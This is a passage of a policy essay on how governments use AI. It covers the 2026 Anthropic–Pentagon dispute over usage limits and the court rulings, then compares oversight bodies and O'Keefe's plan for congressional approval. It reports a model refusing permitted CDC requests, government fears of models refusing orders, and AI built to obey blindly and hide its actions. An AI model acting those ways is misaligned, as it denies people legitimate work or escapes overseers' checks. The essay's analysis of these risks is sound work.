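However, governments often buy AI similar to what the public already uses. NSO tried to restrict Pegasus to governments, whereas AI companies also sell to banks and students. Leaks of these general models from the state matter less, because criminals can often get a similar capability elsewhere. Leaks are more serious when they involve specialised systems or versions without safeguards, such as the versions the UK institute tested.

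Spyware also leaves evidence on the victim's phone, so Citizen Lab could confirm an attack without help from the government responsible. When an agency runs software on its own records to select people for questioning or refuse them visas, the software leaves nothing on their devices. An outside laboratory may then have nothing to examine, so abuse could be common without producing anything like the public record on Pegasus.

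AI also differs from Pegasus in scale. A Pegasus customer needs staff to choose targets and read the results, and the high price of each infection discourages casual use. AI can summarise the messages of thousands of people for the cost of computing. The abuses in Poland and Greece involved limited numbers of targets, so they may understate what a similar government could do with cheaper tools.

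## Can a supplier limit what an exempt government does with AI?

AI companies usually sell their models with a usage policy, a list of things the customer agrees not to do. If the law exempts an army or intelligence service from its AI bans, the supplier's policy may be the only AI-specific limit left. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over two such limits, and two federal courts disagreed about whether the government could blacklist a supplier for keeping them.

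### Usage policies for governments

Companies have loosened their policies for government customers. OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to uncover covert influence campaigns or warn of military activity. Its bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking still applied to those agencies.

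By January 2026, Anthropic's exceptions for the Pentagon had grown to include offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic bans private customers who use Claude for hacking, so it had in effect written its own actor-based exemption.

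Anthropic also gives national security customers a different version of Claude, called Claude Gov. It trains all its models to avoid harmful behaviour. On the commercial version, it can also detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but on Claude Gov the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The difference mattered in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem.

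For a long time, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an any-lawful-use term, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law does not forbid. The term would also have covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

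Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if Anthropic still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive procurement. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential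 to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, this would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as an army boot supplier writing its advertisements.

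Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately, because only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under one of the statutes. It filed both cases on 9 March.

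| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: no suspension of the designation |
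| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued an injunction suspending the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the designation under the procurement law. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled.

Lin's August judgment went further and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The main evidence was a four-page memorandum in which Michael wrote that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Lin reasoned that the procurement law targets covert sabotage, which has little in common with arguing openly about contract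 terms.

The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards that Congress and its own regulations required. It did not tell Congress which milder measures it had considered. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority and some of its claims against individual agencies.

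The judgment didn't oblige the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. A company is therefore protected from punishment for refusing to drop its limits, but the government can still avoid those limits by using a different supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does", whatever its reasons.

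Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. They found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

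In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wrote the act to target "nefarious actors" who use deception. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. If her warning is right, more effective limits leave a supplier more exposed to being labeled a risk.

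The different wording of the two statutes explains part of the conflict. One refers to an "adversary", which is hard to apply to an American company that negotiates openly, while the other refers to "any person", which includes such a company. The wording can't explain why the courts also disagreed about retaliation, since both cases involved the First Amendment and the same events. The D.C. Circuit majority deferred more to the Pentagon on national security, while Lin looked more closely at what officials had written at the time.

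Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

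### The government's case

The government's strongest argument is that an elected president, not the head of an AI company, should decide how the army fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military something it depends on while keeping control over lawful uses of it. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

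Even a narrow restriction could cause trouble in an emergency. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But a commander who needed that exception during a missile attack would have little time to wait for the company to respond.

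The government also feared that Claude might fail during an operation because Anthropic withdrew it or because the model refused an order. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not dispute this. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and tests it first, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

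A model refusing by itself is a more realistic possibility, as the CDC discovered. Training can cause refusals that neither the supplier nor the customer expected, and testing can't cover every situation in a war. This is a good reason to test models thoroughly and keep a second supplier, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, since other companies also train their models to refuse some requests.

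Trump dealt with the fear of withdrawal more directly in June. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a presidential memorandum required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. A government could adopt that rule and still let suppliers exclude particular uses from the start.

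NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. If so, Anthropic's limits would have had little effect on the Pentagon in the short term, and the Pentagon objected mainly to a company having any say.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. Amodei told Michael that the company had proposed the limits because it knew "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. In his public statement, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

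That concession makes the objection temporary, because better models and convincing tests could remove it. The Pentagon can also reply that it has long tested weapons and knows better than a software company what error rate is tolerable in battle. Anthropic, however, knows more about how the model fails. Judging reliability well requires both kinds of knowledge, which favours joint testing over leaving the decision to either side.

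Anthropic's argument about surveillance, by contrast, becomes stronger as models improve. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible in surveilling Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Much of the law's protection depended on how much labour surveillance used to require. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

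Anthropic declined to supply the government with a tool for surveillance. It was not trying to forbid the surveillance itself, and the government could still buy a tool elsewhere. That is the reply to a critic who says that filling gaps in surveillance law is a job for Congress and that nobody elected Anthropic to do it. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic warns that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

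Thayer and Anthropic agree that a company may refuse to sell to the military, but disagree about whether it may sell with conditions. A rule that forced suppliers to choose between unlimited use and no sale would give the state full control of whatever it bought, but could also drive away companies whose products it wants.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI said it accepted use for all lawful purposes but set limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it published tied the weapons limit to existing rules, saying the model would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI planned to run the model in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved.

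After public criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording in early March. Under it, the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it had bought. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". The new surveillance clause did address one of Anthropic's main concerns, though "intentionally" could still allow for data that an agency collects on Americans while looking for someone else.

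Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly agreed in February to allow all lawful uses of its AI on classified systems. In April, *The Information* reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly stated that its AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no veto over lawful operations. None of these agreements has been made public in full, so outsiders cannot tell how much the published limits restrict the government.

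Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. Some of the people who build those suppliers' models did have concerns, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### What "lawful" leaves open

An any-lawful-use term protects people only as far as the law does, and US law has a large gap for personal data that agencies buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's historical location records from a phone company. But apps also collect location data, and data brokers sell it. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought such data, including data on Americans, and that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchases. Its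 staff had searched the American data five times in two and a half years.

With AI, an agency would no longer need to be so sparing. Suppose it buys a year of location records for ten million phones. An analyst might trace a few dozen by hand, but a model could match every phone to a home and workplace, identify which owners attended a particular mosque or protest, and add browsing histories the agency had also bought. If the agency's reading of *Carpenter* is correct, it needs no warrant for any of this. An any-lawful-use term would then permit the whole project, while Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would forbid it.

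The government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. For years, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a law passed after the attacks of September 2001, with the approval of a court that sits in secret. In 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. Until then, a supplier whose contract allowed any lawful use would have had no practical way to object.

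The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban weapons that select targets by themselves, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. A supplier whose contract refers to current policy would therefore want the contract to specify the version in force at signing, so that the Pentagon cannot change the limit alone.

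### What a contract can do

A contractual limit works only if someone notices when the customer breaks it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do and has no technical way to enforce its usage policy there. Anthropic would learn of a breach from a leak, a news report or another contractor. Asking about use can also create distrust. When an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's role in a military operation, Michael cited the conversation as a reason not to trust the company, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

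A supplier that runs the model on its own cloud, with filters, could see more of how a government uses it. But the same request can serve very different purposes. Finding vehicles in a satellite image, for example, may help to rescue their drivers or to kill them. In May, Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the company could not currently build its ban on lethal autonomous warfare into the model, Courthouse News reported.

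The Pentagon can also replace a supplier that refuses. By September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest within the month, according to Constantin. One company's refusal therefore delays a use by some months, unless its rivals also refuse or have much weaker models. A government can use its other powers to put pressure on a supplier, and some commentators suspected the Commerce Department of doing this when it restricted Mythos and Fable in June.

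Contracts are still worth having. With a specific clause in place, an agency has to ask before it exceeds a limit, and its own lawyers and engineers have a reason to object. In this case, the public also learned from the negotiation which limits the Pentagon would not accept, and members of Congress introduced bills in response. The Pentagon accepted tighter wording from OpenAI within days of blacklisting Anthropic, so suppliers have some bargaining power when the customer wants their product.

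A supplier that limits how a government uses its AI can also relax those limits, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all done since 2024. The people the limits protect have no say in that decision, and they generally can't sue if someone breaks the contract, because they aren't parties to it. Anthropic could go to court over its own freedom of speech, but an American whose location data the Pentagon had bought would have no such claim. Constantin points out that a European AI company that refused a military use would also depend on its contract, because the EU AI Act exempts purely military systems.

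## Who oversees exempt agencies, and what would current proposals add?

A supplier's contract protects the public only while the supplier keeps its terms, so people who want lasting limits on exempt agencies usually look to public overseers. A judge or committee can approve a use of AI before it begins. Only this kind of oversight can prevent the first wrongful arrest, but it has to rely on the agency's own account of what the system will do. An inspector who watches the system in use can see its actual errors and stop them if the law allows. An auditor who reviews the system afterwards has the most evidence, but the review may come years too late to help the people harmed.

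National security makes oversight harder. In her 2025 book, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes AI in this field as a "double black box". The outer box is the usual secrecy around security work, and the inner one is the AI itself, whose reasoning even its users may not be able to follow (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025, *The Double Black Box*). An overseer with a security clearance can get past the secrecy but may still be unable to follow the AI's reasoning.

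We can therefore compare overseers by whether they can see classified uses, whether they understand the system, whether they can stop it, and whether they have authority over contractors.

### The 2024 list of prohibited uses

For about 19 months, American intelligence and defence agencies had a list of banned AI uses. The list was in a framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, and it applied to systems that most AI laws exempt. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. They also could not use it to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or let it make the final decision on an asylum claim. A human had to remain part of any presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

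Some of the bans were conditional. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an air strike, but only after rigorous testing and with trained people supervising it. For a further group of "high-impact" uses, such as classifying somebody as a suspected terrorist, agencies had to assess the risks and keep a human in charge. The agencies' own AI officers could waive some of these safeguards.

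President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal. Officials had 90 days to write a new governance policy for national security systems and to issue a classified annex. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish it.

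The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies now have general principles instead of concrete instructions. EPIC also points out that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections cover many noncitizens as well. By contrast, Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) counts the memorandum as one sign that the administration has become more careful since early 2025, when it gave technology firms a relatively free hand.

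These readings are compatible, because Klare compares the memorandum with Trump's earlier policy and EPIC compares it with Biden's. On what an intelligence analyst may not do with AI, EPIC has the stronger argument. Analysts and journalists could look up the 2024 list. But the list was always easy to undo, since presidents could write or delete it without a vote in Congress.

### The budget office's rules for civilian agencies

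Civilian agencies have more detailed rules. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their impact, train the staff who use them and give people a way to appeal. They are supposed to stop using a system that doesn't comply.

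The rules also apply to AI that a contractor runs for an agency, so an agency cannot avoid them by outsourcing. Most agencies must publish an annual list of their AI uses. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the safeguards, and the rules do not cover national security systems, so the public may not hear about a tool that counts as one. An immigration agency's software for sorting applications would normally be on the list, while an intelligence service's software for sorting the same people would not.

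The June memorandum names M-25-21 as a model for the new national security policy. If officials follow M-25-21 closely, intelligence agencies could again have to carry out testing and impact assessments, though they probably wouldn't have to publish lists or offer appeals.

### The autonomous weapons directive

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 is an example of internal approval before use. The current version, from January 2023, requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before soldiers receive them. The reviewers are under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They have the clearances to see everything and the authority to refuse approval, but they work for the department seeking the weapon.

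Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". An analyst quoted in Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2023 text also exempts some weapons from the senior review: operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, provided they target equipment, not people. The directive does not cover autonomous hacking tools, and Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies do.

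Outsiders know very little about how strict the reviews are. According to a Congressional Research Service report that Lawfare quotes, no weapon was known to have gone through the process by 2019. That could mean the military was building nothing that needed a review, or that it categorized its projects so that they wouldn't need one.

Trump's memorandum told the Pentagon to update the directive by early September and then review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by early December. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the once obscure directive as central to a debate over whether the government has adequate limits on AI in bombing.

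The Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants working by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs Congress's authorisation. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo of 30 November in which the officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They still plan to consult Congress by the end of December. The secretary may be able to build much of the command before Congress approves it.

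### Inspectors general and auditors

Each large federal agency has an inspector general, who investigates waste and abuse within the agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can read classified files and subpoena documents from contractors, which gives them more access than most overseers have, but they can't order an agency to stop anything. The defence secretary can block some of their inquiries into intelligence or operations, but has to tell Congress.

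Inspectors general also have less protection from dismissal than their role suggests. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful because the president had not given Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate anyone. Their offices kept working, and in December 2025 the Pentagon's inspectors criticised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for sending details of planned air strikes over the messaging app Signal. Even so, officials who have seen a predecessor dismissed may hesitate to open an inquiry, and that effect can't be measured.

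Before Storch's dismissal, the DoD Office of Inspector General examined the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which sets the department's AI policies. The inspector general's report, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), is public only in redacted form. The announcement of the results said some of the AI office's work was overdue.

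The AI office used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defence, but in 2025 the department moved it down the hierarchy, placing it under the under secretary for research and engineering. Critics expected the move to sideline the office. In Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026), one of the office's leaders responds that it can now deliver AI faster, which does not reassure anyone who hoped the office would sometimes reject uses of AI.

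An October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at Pentagon AI projects that included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials told the auditors that projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines on responsible AI. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes a GAO audit, probably the same one, that found the AI oversight office 70 per cent understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI unfinished. The main council for coordinating the work had gone months without meeting.

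Congress also relies on reports that the Pentagon writes about itself, and the number it requires each year rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. The Pentagon now drafts some of them with AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said AI can cut the staff work on a report from 200 hours to five (Fortune, 2026). This could free officials for more useful work. But Congress requests these reports partly to make the department think hard about the answers, and using AI could mean that nobody there does.

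### The surveillance court and the privacy board

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the main American example of approval by outsiders. Its 11 federal judges sit in secret and decide whether the government may watch suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. They see classified evidence, can appoint outside experts to advise them, and can refuse a request or order a company to carry one out.

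The court doesn't approve individual targets under Section 702, the largest programme and the one that the lawyers and journalists in the *Clapper* case could not challenge. Each year its judges review the government's general rules for choosing foreigners abroad to target and for searching what it has collected, which includes many Americans' messages. In an opinion released in 2023, the court described FBI searches that broke these rules, including one for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court knew about the searches because Justice Department auditors had found them. The FBI later tightened its procedures.

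AI will make this weakness matter more. The court's control is strongest when it decides whether an agency may collect data. An agency that already holds data lawfully may be able to analyze it with a far more capable model without a new order, unless the approved search rules prevent this. The court also has no say when an agency buys data from a broker.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was meant to look at such questions across agencies. Congress gave it five seats and access to classified counter-terrorism programmes. It can't stop a programme, and it needs the attorney general's help to subpoena a private company. Its influence comes from publishing what it finds. Its 2014 report on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, for example, added to the pressure that led Congress to end the practice in 2015.

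In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). A judge ruled in May that two of the dismissals were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Travis LeBlanc, one of those two members, told Hendrix of Tech Policy Press that the board needs at least three members to conduct business. The board still lacked a quorum in September, according to PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which announced that the board did not use AI.

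By April 2026, the board's only member was Beth Williams, a Republican who served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. The board still published a report that month supporting the Section 702 powers. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, told people not to "fall for it". The board's spokesperson said that earlier rules allow staff reports without a quorum (Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026)). The report may be right about Section 702, but a board with members from both parties could have given it an authority that one member cannot. Williams's term was due to end in January 2026, and members may stay for only a year after that.

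| Existing US check | Sees classified uses? | Understands the AI? | Can stop a use? | Reaches contractors? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office rules | National security systems excluded | Depends on the agency | Yes, from inside the agency | Yes | In force |
| Weapons directive | Yes | Probably, with Pentagon testers | Yes, from inside the Pentagon | Yes, when they build weapons | Revision ordered in June |
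| Inspectors general | Mostly | Varies | No | Yes, for documents | Working, after the 2025 dismissals |
| Surveillance court | Yes, in its own cases | Partly, with expert advice | Yes | Companies it orders to help | Working |
| Privacy board | Yes, on counter-terrorism | Partly | No | Only through the attorney general | One member in April, no quorum |

Most of the overseers who can stop an AI system work for the agency that uses it. The surveillance court is the exception, but it deals with surveillance rather than AI as such.

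### Prior approval in the Netherlands

The Dutch intelligence services need permission from outsiders for their most intrusive methods. Under the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, a service that wants to hack a computer or tap a phone first asks the responsible minister. If the minister agrees, a committee called the TIB checks whether the minister's permission is lawful. At least two of its three members have long experience as judges, and the third has been a technical expert. The minister can't overrule a refusal. In an emergency the service may start at once, and the TIB decides soon afterwards. A separate body, the CTIVD, inspects operations during and after they take place.

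The TIB refuses a few per cent of requests, according to its annual reports. This low rate could mean that applicants are careful or that the committee is lenient. The TIB's decisions on internet cables are better evidence of how strict it is. The 2017 law allowed the services to intercept cable traffic in bulk, but the TIB rejected early requests as too broad, and the services had to delay and narrow their plans.

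The services complained that strict prior approval made them too slow against Russian and Chinese hackers. A temporary law in 2024 gave them more freedom when investigating countries with offensive hacking programmes and moved some checks from the TIB to the CTIVD. In return, the CTIVD gained the power to halt these operations and have data destroyed. The services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, had resigned over the plan in 2022 because it would stop him from judging the technical risks of a hack in advance.

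That compromise is sensible for AI if the inspectors have enough staff. Nobody can fully predict how a model will behave with new data, so a committee that approves it once on paper may approve something different from what the agency ends up using. An inspector who can later halt the model's use reduces this risk. Hubert's objection still applies to actions that are hard to undo, such as breaking into a hospital's network.

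Britain has a similar system, in which a minister and then a judge must approve a warrant, but the judges depend heavily on what agencies tell them. In 2019, the country's surveillance commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security service, had been storing data without the safeguards that the law required. Judges had approved warrants assuming those safeguards worked. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully for years.

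Both systems were also built mainly to control how services gather information. Dutch law comes closer to supervising AI because it requires permission for some automated analysis of bulk intercepts, but neither country has a judge who approves each model an intelligence service wants to use.

### A plan for approval by Congress

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, proposes that Congress approve the riskiest government AI systems one at a time. O'Keefe models the plan loosely on the Senate's power to confirm or reject a president's nominees to run departments.

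Congress would first name "Protected Use Cases", the areas where AI could most threaten the constitutional order. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Many agencies would have no protected uses, so a weather service, for example, could adopt any AI it chose.

A statute would then ban AI in those areas unless Congress had specifically allowed it. The Posse Comitatus Act similarly forbids regular troops to enforce domestic law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The statute would allow narrow AI from the start, meaning systems that do a limited task and are unlikely to replace many officials. It would also allow testing and development, since an agency can't describe a system to Congress before building it.

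To use anything else, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal describing the model, its safeguards and the test results. The proposal would also list who may operate the model and for what, explain how overseers could check it, and list which later changes need no new permission. For example, an agency might be free to fix security flaws, but not to use a tool for detecting tax fraud to examine political donations.

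Congress could negotiate over the proposal and would then vote on it as an ordinary bill for the president to sign. The law could expire on a fixed date, limit the number of users at first, or cancel the permission if the agency broke a condition. Every other system in the protected area would stay banned.

Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, and so would suppliers who wilfully helped them. The Institute for Law and AI compares these penalties to those in the Antideficiency Act, which punishes officials who spend money Congress has not provided, but nobody is known to have been convicted under that Act in more than a century. The Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, and it belongs to the same executive branch as the offenders. The penalties might frighten suppliers more, since a company also has to worry about the next administration.

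Finally, Congress would get its own experts, so that it would not depend on the executive branch to explain that branch's systems. They would work in what O'Keefe provisionally calls the Congressional AI Research Office. Staff with security clearances and secure computers could examine classified proposals and let members try out a prototype. Each party would have its own staff, alongside some shared nonpartisan experts, and the majority would get more money.

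### Why obedient AI changes the argument

O'Keefe's main reason for the plan is that officials restrain the president they serve. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, a duty to obey the law and, unlike a president, a realistic fear of prosecution. Some will refuse an illegal order or tell a reporter about it. An AI system that replaced them could be built to always obey and to hide what it did, and it would have no reputation to lose. The worry about AI-enabled coups comes from the same replacement of officials with obedient AI, but O'Keefe's plan also deals with everyday abuse short of a coup.

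He gives the example of a system that combines lawfully collected data from many agencies with purchased records and security camera footage. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and recommends whom to prosecute. It would probably find thousands of real crimes that nobody had noticed. A government could also use it to prosecute its opponents while ignoring its friends' crimes. Each defendant might be guilty, and courts rarely accept the defence that prosecutors chose someone for political reasons.

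Miller Center's *Losing public law values* concludes that AI seems to weaken two informal checks on intelligence work: leaks and disagreements between agencies. Fewer people would know about an operation, so fewer could object to it. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to reach the federal workforce eventually, whichever party is in power.

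The argument is easy to overstate, because human officials have carried out many illegal orders, and the bulk collection of phone records went on for years before Edward Snowden revealed it. A well-designed AI system might also keep better records than people do. But those records help only if someone outside the agency has a right to read them, a right that congressional approval could guarantee in advance.

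### The objection that Congress is gridlocked

Congress struggles to pass its own budget on time, which raises doubts about whether it can handle technical reviews. O'Keefe accepts that this concern is reasonable and that polarisation could leave the government unable to use tools it needs, but he argues that letting AI transform government without stronger oversight from Congress would be worse. He adds that legislators already make detailed decisions about which weapons to buy, and that early Congresses even set soldiers' daily rations.

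Under present law, an agency can usually go ahead with a system if Congress does nothing. Under the plan's default ban, it would have to wait for Congress to act, so the burden of gridlock would shift from the public to the agency. That would help block a tool for repression, but it would be a serious disadvantage if the system would have found kidnapped children. Agencies under pressure might also stretch the exceptions by calling a system "narrow" or by "testing" it on real suspects for years. O'Keefe thinks carefully defining testing is a manageable drafting task, though someone would still have to enforce the definition.

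Congress can also fail by approving everything if the president's party controls both chambers. But the vote would be public, except for classified details, so voters would know whom to blame.

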